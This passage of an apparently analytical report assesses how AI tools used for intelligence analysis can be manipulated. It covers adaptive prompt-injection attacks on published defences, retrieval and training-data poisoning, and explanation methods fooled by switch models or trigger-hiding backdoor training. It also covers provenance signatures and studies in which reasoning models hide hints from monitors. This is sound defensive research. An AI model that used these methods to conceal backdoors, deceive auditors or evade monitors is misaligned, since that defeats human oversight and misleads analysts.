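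Unwanted actions are easier to detect and score than omissions. In the GeminiJack case, also in the report, instructions hidden in shared documents and calendar entries caused a workplace search tool to send data to an outside server. An investigator can find such a transfer in the logs, and a tester can automatically score whether it happened. Omissions don't appear in logs. To score one, a tester has to decide what the summary should have contained, and with thousands of summaries would probably ask another model to judge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such automated judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

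### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, co-written by several researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the broadest test of these defences. It attacks 12 published defences, tailoring each attack to the defence's design. Two mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. The other ten are relevant to hostile documents and use several different approaches.

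Marking methods are meant to clarify the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. Spotlighting adds markers that separate the two and tells the model to treat them differently. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the documents, so that the model reads the genuine request last. Both require few resources because they leave the model unchanged.

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, putting their own above the user's and accepting none from documents. They use examples with planted instructions and reward the model for completing the original task. StruQ and MetaSecAlign both work roughly like this.

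Filters are separate, usually smaller models that check a document before the main model reads it, or check the main model's output before the user sees it, and block anything suspicious. Nasr and colleagues tested the filters Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

Two more defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model fails to repeat the word, the document probably contains an instruction. MELON runs the main model a second time with a neutral request to summarise what its tools returned. If the model tries the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the documents rather than the user.

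The table shows how often attacks on these defences succeeded. A dash means that the paper's main text gives no separate figure.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | – | above 90% |
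| PIGuard | Filter | – | 71% |
| MELON | Secret second run | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Data Sentinel, which the researchers scored differently, also failed in every case. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. They were not dishonest, but they mostly reused old attacks or ran general-purpose ones that nobody had adapted to the defence.

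These rates show that a capable attacker can beat the defences, but they do not measure how often a real one would. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacker could see the filter's score after each attempt. An opponent facing a tool on a top-secret network gets no such feedback, unless it can rehearse on a commercial copy of the same filter. However, attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded three times in four, which suggests that secrecy gives little protection.

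The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This doesn't mean that each participant could break every defence. But an intelligence service can also put many people on one problem, so the collective figure is a reasonable guide to what it could do.

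Nasr and colleagues still see some use for filters, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They found no comparable benefit from marking, since the same kinds of attack worked with and without it. They did not test designs that limit what a model can do once it has been fooled, such as CaMeL, which several of them had helped develop. They also did not test methods that compare answers across sources, such as RobustRAG, whose certificate covers adaptive attacks if the opponent has planted few enough documents.

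### Training against attacks that keep changing

The criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second* applies mainly to training on a fixed collection of attacks. Drawing on experience with image models, the paper argues that training gives meaningful protection only if the developer keeps searching for new attacks on the model as it improves. Adversarial training of image classifiers takes so much computation because it runs this same search during training.

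OpenAI has since adopted this approach on a large scale. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, sends an attack, observes the response and tries again, and OpenAI uses the results directly to train its commercial models. The company credits GPT-Red with a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of direct injection, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. That test does not measure resistance to hostile documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat.

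More attacks do not necessarily make better training material. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Both tools attacked the same small language model on 560 practice tasks. One succeeded on 69% of them and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks.

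The copy trained on more attacks did worse. Its worst result was 19 hijacked tasks out of 40, compared with 11 for the other copy. This difference could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it to the tools repeatedly rewording a few successful techniques. A supplier who tells an agency that its model has survived thousands of attacks should therefore also be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

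Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. On AgentDojo, the set of tasks also used to test CaMeL, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. These results are much better than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the attackers and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

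PIPETTE did not make the model overcautious. One retrained model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62% it completed before retraining. In one test from the same study, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the model behind it completed the user's task only 16% of the time, because the filter discards the whole document along with the hidden line. In the port example, this would let the navy suppress a genuine local report by getting a suspicious sentence into it, perhaps through a reader's comment. An agency could reduce this risk by sending blocked documents to an analyst instead of deleting them.

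### Developers' own figures

Developers now publish prompt injection results for their commercial models, often using tests from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan's benchmark estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with 1,810 attacks selected from the competitions of early 2026, covering coding, software tool use and computer operation.

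Gray Swan also publishes its own results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers models released as late as November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* repeats some of the tracker's injection scores.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier |
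| Meta's Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show why it is risky to compare rows from different reports. The attacks, model version or safeguards may have differed. Astra's 8.5% is clearly an improvement on Sol's 27.0%, because OpenAI reports them side by side, but how Astra compares with Opus 5 is much less clear. In Gray Swan's own results, Anthropic's models came close behind Gemini 4 Argon.

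Astra did better in OpenAI's internal tests, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI ran those tests with GPT-Red, the same type of attacker it had used in training, so Gray Swan's test is better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan's test still has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticised, because it uses attacks that people devised in earlier competitions and nobody adapted them to Astra. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

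The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If attempts are independent, an attacker should succeed against Opus 5 about 3% of the time within 15 attempts, not far from the reported 2.0%. The same assumption fails badly for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated software through a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With independent attempts, it would have reached almost 100%. Successes must therefore have been concentrated in some scenarios, while others withstood everything the attacker tried. An agency cannot tell from an average which group its own tool belongs to.

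Results also depend on the setting. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For its successor, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks, or 2.09% with added safeguards. It also reports that results varied by a factor of about ten across four settings. An agency that wants a model to search and summarise documents would learn little from a coding score.

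Safeguards outside the model have helped, but not consistently. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of web browsing environments. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each result came from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is roughly 30 to 45 successes, which could all have come from one badly protected environment or been spread across nearly all the environments. In the graphical interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

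The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best published browser result, in which, by Anthropic's account, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 divided by 129, the usual 95% limit when a test finds no failures). A real opponent would look for the vulnerable ones rather than choose at random.

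Agencies that need to run a model on an isolated network may face a greater risk than these figures for closed commercial models suggest. Open-weight models suit such networks well because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, but iAfrica reports that they were generally easier to manipulate in Gray Swan's tests. Attacks on Nemotron, an open-weight model, succeeded in 94.3% of cases. An agency that chose such a model for secrecy would need to test it and add its own protection.

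Gray Swan's results are independent in the sense that the company says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also tests models for developers and creates benchmarks with Nvidia. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped design a Gray Swan competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who reported the results, include staff from both bodies and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that every model was successfully attacked.

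### Slanted summaries

That competition is closer to an analyst's problem than most tests because entrants had to hide the attack, and a user who sees a normal answer has no reason to look further. But the harm still came mainly from actions the model took. Gray Swan's scenarios for Astra, for example, involved stealing or destroying data, compromising a system and moving money without permission.

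In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacks on two of the defences targeted the model's answer. For StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a fixed phrase instead of the correct answer. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one requested, such as deciding whether a message was spam when the user wanted to know whether its tone was positive. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. These results show that a hostile document can control what a model writes as well as what it does. An analyst would notice a fixed phrase or an answer to the wrong question, but might not notice a missing report.

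Resistance to unwanted actions probably carries over to summaries to some extent, since a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents should also ignore one about what to leave out. The protection may well be weaker, because a request to concentrate on civilian traffic could be a reasonable editorial note, unlike a plainly harmful request to send a password to a stranger. Checking whether an action serves the user's request is also less useful here, because the analyst did ask for a summary. MELON has nothing to compare if the model takes no action in either run.

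No public test appears to have measured this on intelligence-style tasks. AgentDojo and Gray Swan's benchmarks concern office software, code and web browsing. A suitable test would give the system the same ten documents many times, with and without the hidden line, and compare how often it reaches the same judgement:

$$\text{slant}=P(\text{"deployment likely"}\mid\text{no hidden line})-P(\text{"deployment likely"}\mid\text{hidden line})$$

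Suppose the system calls a deployment likely in 80 of 100 runs without the planted instruction and in 50 of 100 with it. The slant would be 30 percentage points, even if every summary looked sound on its own. This comparison doesn't need a model to judge the prose quality, but somebody still has to classify each conclusion. It would also help to record whether the instruction survived each step. If the final paragraph is sound, the summarising model could have dropped the instruction, or it could have passed it on to a later drafting model that ignored it. The agency would need to know which happened before replacing either model.

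### Poisoned collections

A planted document can also mislead without giving any instruction. In an influential early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five false texts for each target question in collections, some containing millions of documents. The system then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

That figure covers both steps of the attack, getting the attacker's texts retrieved and changing the model's answer. The size of the collection offered little protection because the system passed only five texts to the model by default, and the attacker could supply all five.

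*PoisonedRAG* used questions with short factual answers, and the attacker knew the questions in advance. An analyst's question is usually broader, and the opponent would have to guess its wording. That may not be very hard, since a navy loading its ships can predict that someone will ask whether it is doing so.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on several question sets. The attacks worked well on the standard sets but were much less effective on expanded versions, so early success rates may not apply to every collection. None of the defences gave robust protection. PRA-RAG's much lower attack success rate came from a test with a far smaller share of poisoned texts than *PoisonedRAG* could achieve.

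Defences against hidden instructions do not help here, and comparing answers across sources works only while most documents are honest. The agency therefore still has to judge where each document came from and whether to trust its source.

### How few documents can poison a model's training

Planted text can also enter a model during training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

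The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size. If the attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, the largest training set would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Smaller experiments varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the points in training at which the poisoned data appeared. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further.

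If an attack needs a fixed number of planted documents, the attacker can offset data cleaning by publishing more of them. For 250 documents to survive a filter that removes 90%, the attacker could publish 2,500, which is easy for someone who can generate text automatically. To stop such an attacker, the developer would need an almost perfect filter or a limit on how much training text can come from any one source.

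The main experiment used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. An analyst would notice this immediately, so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a model quietly play down naval activity. The experiment tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The researchers matched the amount of training text to each model's size to use computing power efficiently, whereas commercial developers often train on much more text. They also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not measure how many would have survived a commercial developer's collection and cleaning.

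Source flooding needs no trigger. It aims to change ordinary answers to ordinary questions, so the false text has to compete with everything else the model has read on the subject. The model has read nothing else about a made-up trigger phrase, which may be one reason why 250 documents were enough. By the same reasoning, false claims about a famous naval base would probably need far more, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

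## Tests of whether explanations and provenance records reveal manipulation

When a hostile image or document gets past a model's defences, an analyst might still catch the error by checking why the model gave its answer or where the material came from. Shaza Arif doubts that this offers much protection. Her 2025 opinion article for The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence, argues that explainability can expose spurious correlations and shifts in data, but makes models more transparent without making them more robust. Most tests of this claim involve no human subjects, so they measure whether a manipulated output leaves a visible sign but not whether an analyst would notice it.

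### How explanations assign credit

A saliency map colours each pixel according to how much a small change to it would alter the model's score for a label. Integrated gradients refines this by adding up these sensitivities as a blank picture gradually turns into the real one. Both methods require access to the inside of the model, whereas LIME uses only the model's answers. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for example with parts of the picture hidden. It then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model's answers to these copies, and presents the weights as the explanation.

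SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among the players who earned it. The credit for feature $i$ is its average contribution over all the sets $S$ of other features that it could join:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the model's score when it sees only the features in $S$.

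Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a warship as a merchant ship, and the picture has two features, the hull and a patch on the deck. The score for "merchant ship" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.2 with only the hull visible, 0.7 with only the patch visible and 0.9 with both visible. Adding the hull raises the score by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on whether the patch is already visible, so the hull is credited with the average, 0.15. Adding the patch raises it by 0.6 or 0.7, so the patch is credited with 0.65. The two credits add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Real images have too many features to try every combination, so software estimates the credits from a sample of combinations.

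In this example the explanation reveals the attack because it attributes four fifths of a judgement about a ship to a painted pattern. The argument for using explanations as a defence is that this should happen often, since an attacker who wants the picture to look normal can't change the hull or superstructure much and so has to use features that a person would consider irrelevant.

### Using explanations to detect attacks

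Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested this idea on small photographs and handwritten digits. They calculated SHAP values for the last layer before the output, which for the photographs gave 640 numbers per picture. A second network then learned to use these values to tell normal pictures from attacked ones. In one example, an altered photograph of a car still looked like a car, but its SHAP values combined patterns typical of cars with patterns typical of cats.

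The detector's ROC-AUC was 0.97 on both kinds of image. It did about as well on types of attack left out of its training, which suggests that it had learned something common to many attacks. However, none of the attackers took the detector into account, and Fidel and colleagues left that test to future work.

Another early detector, AmI, shows why the omission matters. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to protect face recognition. Its developers swapped eyes, noses and mouths between photographs to find the neurons that respond to each. AmI runs a second copy of the network with those neurons strengthened and the others weakened. It rejects a picture if the two copies name different people, because the original answer probably depended on something other than the face. It caught 94% of attacked pictures and wrongly rejected 9.9% of genuine ones.

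A few months later, Carlini (2019) reported in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that AmI caught none of his altered pictures. He altered pictures to fool the original network alone, checked whether the strengthened copy made the same mistake, and tried again if it did not. This always worked, after a median of 25 attempts.

The two results are compatible. If the median was 25, a single attempt would usually have failed, which roughly fits the original 94%. AmI might therefore stop an opponent who gets only one try and never learns the outcome. It would not stop one who can practise on a copy, and a navy has months to do that before painting a deck.

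*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) found that AmI caught only 19% and 40% of two kinds of patch attack at the default setting for how much to strengthen the chosen neurons. Ma and colleagues could reproduce the published 97% and 98% only by changing the setting, and each type of attack needed its own value. An agency can't choose a value to suit an attack it hasn't seen. With another value, AmI caught the pictures that had evaded it in their rerun of Carlini's attack, but they had made those pictures to beat the old setting. They did not run a new attack against the new setting or report how many genuine pictures it would reject.

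Patch detectors have done better against informed attackers. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) looks for the dense clusters of strongly active neurons that a patch tends to produce in a detector's first layer. Earlier tools counted a neuron as important if its activity exceeded one fixed threshold, so an attacker could design a patch that kept activity just below it. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds and examines how the clusters change from one to the next.

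On photographs of people and everyday objects, SpaNN distinguished clean pictures from successfully attacked ones with 86–95% accuracy. It did about as well on patches that had failed to fool the object detector. The researchers also designed patches to evade SpaNN. Giving evasion more weight in the design reduced the patches' effect on the object detector faster than it reduced SpaNN's ability to find them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's own developers and covers only one method of designing patches. Each single patch also covered a fifth of the box around its target in a photograph taken at ground level. A patch on a ship in a satellite image might cover too few pixels to form a recognisable cluster.

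The same approach may extend to intercepted signals. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) reports that, for software that identifies types of radio signal, Shapley values fell and more of them turned negative as the attack grew stronger. A weak attack would presumably change the values less.

### Attacks on the explanation itself

Slack and colleagues exposed a basic weakness of LIME and SHAP in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). Both methods question a model with artificially altered inputs, and these often look unlike real data. A dishonest supplier can therefore train a small classifier $d$ to recognise them and use it as a switch:

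$$f(x)=\begin{cases}f_{\text{biased}}(x)&\text{if } d(x) \text{ indicates real data}\\ f_{\text{innocent}}(x)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers built such a model for COMPAS, a set of records used to study predictions of reoffending. It discriminated by race on real records and gave unbiased answers on the altered ones. Once the model distinguished the two accurately enough, neither LIME nor SHAP identified race as the most important feature. A supplier could use the same method to hide that a document-sorting tool discards everything about one port.

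Later researchers found that they could detect such a switch by comparing the model's behaviour on real and altered inputs. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, got round that check by removing the switch. They trained a backdoored model with an added penalty for being sensitive to its own trigger:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{j\in\text{trigger}}\left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z_j}\right|$$

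The first term trains the model to perform its task, including the backdoor. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows with the effect a tiny change in each trigger feature $z_j$ would have on the score $\hat y$ for the attacker's chosen label. The model can satisfy both terms because the score can depend heavily on whether the trigger is present but barely react to small changes once it is.

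In Kumar and Kasyap's example, a fraud detector's trigger is an unusually large transaction. Integrated gradients gives the amount an importance of 0.41 without the penalty and 0.00 with it. With the penalty, card type and distance, which are not part of the trigger, get 0.22 and 0.19. Across four tabular datasets, Kumar and Kasyap report that the trigger's importance stayed below 0.02 while the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. The auditor had full access to the finished model, including its weights, but this did not help reveal the trigger.

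This attack requires control of training, so only a supplier or someone who has infiltrated one could carry it out. It defeats particular methods of explanation but not every kind of inspection. An auditor who already had a record containing the trigger could replace its values with ordinary ones and see the answer change. However, it is hard to get such a record before the opponent uses the trigger.

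An attacker who can only alter the input may still be able to change a saliency map while barely changing the model's score. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the score changes at a constant rate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a tiny step across a border hardly affects the score but can abruptly change the rates, which saliency maps display.

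These attacks no longer need access to the model's internals. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) changed saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP in a single step, using only the model's predictions and explanations. The predicted class stayed the same, and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the problem to models that combine images and text. In the port case, an opponent could leave a correct "warship" label unchanged but make the explanation highlight the water beside the ship. An analyst who has learned to distrust odd explanations might then reject a correct detection.

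An attack that changes the answer but leaves the explanation looking normal is more useful to an opponent trying to hide something. Explanations can also help attackers plan. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) uses SHAP values to choose which parts of an image to alter.

Some of these failures reflect the model's behaviour more than a flaw in the explanation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests largely ignore changes in the model's output. If an altered picture makes a classifier much less certain, a faithful explanation should change too, and a method that produced the same heat map would be worse than one whose heat map changed.

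### Explanations with a guarantee

One proposed defence, listed in the 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, is to combine several explanation methods, since an attack on one may not work on the others. But the attacks by Pesce and Wei worked on three methods, so agreement between methods provides limited reassurance.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, offer a proof instead. Their method works with text classifiers that vote. The system hides most of the words in a document at random, asks the model for a label, repeats this about 1,000 times and returns the most common label. EnsembleSHAP scores each word by how often the copies that contain it vote for the winning label:

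$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,P(\text{vote for the winning label}\mid\text{word } i \text{ is visible})$$

An attacker who changes one word can only affect the votes of copies in which that word is visible. Suppose a text has ten words and each copy shows two. There are 45 possible copies, and each word appears in nine. If the vote on the original text was 25–20 for "relevant", the attacker has to change at least three of those nine votes to make it "irrelevant". Because all the changed votes come from copies that show the altered word, the attack moves that word up the list of suspects.

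From this, Wang and Jia derive a minimum number of altered words that must appear among the most important ones whenever an attack within a stated limit has changed the label. The minimum falls as the attacker changes more words. In a test on film reviews with a backdoor, the five highest-scoring words included on average 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for ordinary Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Wang and Jia calculated the Shapley values for the underlying model; calculating them for the vote would have taken too long.

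An agency could use EnsembleSHAP on a tool that labels documents as relevant or irrelevant. The explanation adds almost no computation, but the voting takes about 1,000 model runs per document. EnsembleSHAP does not apply directly to a language model that writes a summary, because free text has no single label to vote on.

### When insight is enough

Arif is right that explaining a wrong answer does not correct it, but the explanation can still protect the agency, depending on what the agency does next. In *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019), an attacker who knew the detection strategy fooled a classifier on 99.95% of attempts with small colour photographs. The detector still ranked attacked pictures as more suspicious than normal ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97. An agency that held back the suspicious pictures and examined them by other means would have avoided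 most of the errors.

That only works if the attack leaves a trace that the opponent cannot easily remove. The agency also needs a fallback, such as a radar image or an analyst with time to look. A false-alarm rate as high as AmI's would leave analysts very little time.

Detecting an adversarial patch is more useful in intelligence analysis than in most other uses of AI. An analyst who finds a patch on a ship's deck learns that someone wants to hide the ship, whereas detecting a patch on a road sign does little for a self-driving car unless it can also read the sign. SpaNN's ability to detect failed patches would be useful for the same reason, since even an unsuccessful attempt shows what the opponent wants to hide.

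Explanations can also help before a tool goes into use. If heat maps show that a ship classifier relies on the naval berth and ignores the vessel, its developers can collect better training images and retrain it. The retraining makes the classifier more robust, but without the heat maps the developers might not have known what to fix. This kind of inspection finds accidental flaws much more easily than deliberate deception by a supplier. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a supplier can disguise an unfair model from an auditor who sees all its predictions but relies on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model. The review concludes that such audits can be useful in practice, but that their guarantees are limited.

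### Citations and visible reasoning

Analysts who use language models get explanations in the form of citations and, with some models, a written chain of reasoning. They will rarely see SHAP values.

Citations are the easier of the two to check. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people compare the answers of four search tools with the pages they cited. Only 52% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. At that rate, if errors were independent, all ten citations in a paragraph would support their sentences about 5% of the time. The problem persisted in later tools. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reported that journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of roughly 3,000 answers to questions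 about the news.

A citation can also support a sentence without having influenced it. The model may have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) estimated that this could be true of up to 57% of citations. An analyst who removed such a document as unreliable would expect the judgement to change, but it might not.

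Even perfect citations would not expose a planted shipping notice, because the notice does contain the false claim. But they can show how weak the support for a claim is. If the sentence "no loading has taken place" cites only one notice from the opposing navy's ministry, an analyst can discount it at once. Revealing omitted reports requires a different remedy, such as a list of every document the system retrieved, with the unused ones marked.

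Visible reasoning could be more useful, because it might reveal that a hidden line changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested something close to this. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. Some hints were a user's stated opinion, and others were in the question's metadata, much as a hidden line might be in a web page. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint, so length and detail are poor signs that an explanation is complete.

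Later work suggests that this depends on how much the model needs to reason. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to conceal their aims when a task was too difficult to complete without writing out the steps. Visible reasoning may therefore expose an elaborate plan more reliably than a small nudge, such as leaving two reports out of a summary, which takes very little thought. In 2026, developers generally still treated visible reasoning as useful for monitoring, but not as a complete account of how models reach their answers.

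To check for manipulation without relying on the model's own explanation, an agency can delete one retrieved document at a time and rerun the question. If the conclusion changes from "no deployment" to "deployment likely" whenever the shipping notice is missing, that notice deserves attention, whatever reasoning the model gives. With ten documents, this takes ten extra runs, plus repeats to allow for random variation. The test works less well against flooding, because if an adversary plants six documents, deleting one leaves the other five in place.

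### Signed provenance records

Explanations trace an answer back to a document or an image, and a provenance record shows where that item came from. The main open standard for provenance records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the port with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one pixel changed. It puts the hash into a record called a manifest, together with statements about details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a known organisation, often the maker of the camera or software. If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software adds a new signed manifest that refers to the first.

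Anyone who receives the file can then recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the record, check the signature, and confirm that a trusted issuer issued the certificate. If all three checks succeed, the recipient knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. The checks do not establish that the content is true. The navy could moor decoys at the quay and let an honest photographer sign a picture of them, and a ministry could sign its own false shipping notice.

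Even a signature can mislead if the signing device has a flaw. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III after a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed picture from an image the camera had not taken. The cryptography worked as designed, so the false picture carried a valid signature. An agency would therefore have to check certificates against current revocation lists and reconsider pictures it had already accepted.

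Missing records are a more common problem. The record is usually stored as metadata, which a screenshot or an upload to a social network can remove. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a notice in the video's description. That year, the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners recommended a partial fix in *Content Credentials*. They advised combining the signed record with an invisible watermark and a stored fingerprint of the image, so that someone who finds a stripped copy can look up the original record.

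When few genuine items carry provenance records, a missing record is only weak evidence of manipulation. If 2% of genuine local photographs had valid records and no fakes did, a missing record would raise the odds that a photograph was fake by only about 2%. An agency that rejected every photograph without a valid record would lose 98% of the genuine ones, probably including those from residents who had good reason not to identify themselves.

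Provenance records are more useful where an intelligence agency can insist on them. It could require a satellite company to sign every image at the ground station, then reject any file whose signature fails, including pictures an opponent altered in transit. If a news agency signs everything it publishes, a missing or invalid signature would also expose a forged picture attributed to it. Against source flooding, signatures could help the intelligence agency count publishers instead of documents. But an opponent who publishes under six names could obtain six certificates or leave the documents unsigned, like most genuine pages.

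## Experiments with people who check AI output

An odd heat map or a missing signature protects an agency only if an analyst notices it and then doubts the AI's answer. Experiments can measure how often people do this, but researchers have mostly run them on students and paid online participants, often with an AI that was wrong but not under attack.

### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a simulated military identification task in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds to identify it by the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly hidden in the pictures. In some rounds, they then received a suggestion described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In others, they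 received no suggestion. The researchers decided at random whether each suggestion was right, so the errors attributed to the AI did not result from an attack.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the suggestion came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that greater knowledge corrects this. The fall to 16% does not show on its own that the most knowledgeable people made fewer mistakes, because they may also have ignored good advice. The appendix offers some support for the conclusion. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background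 increased.

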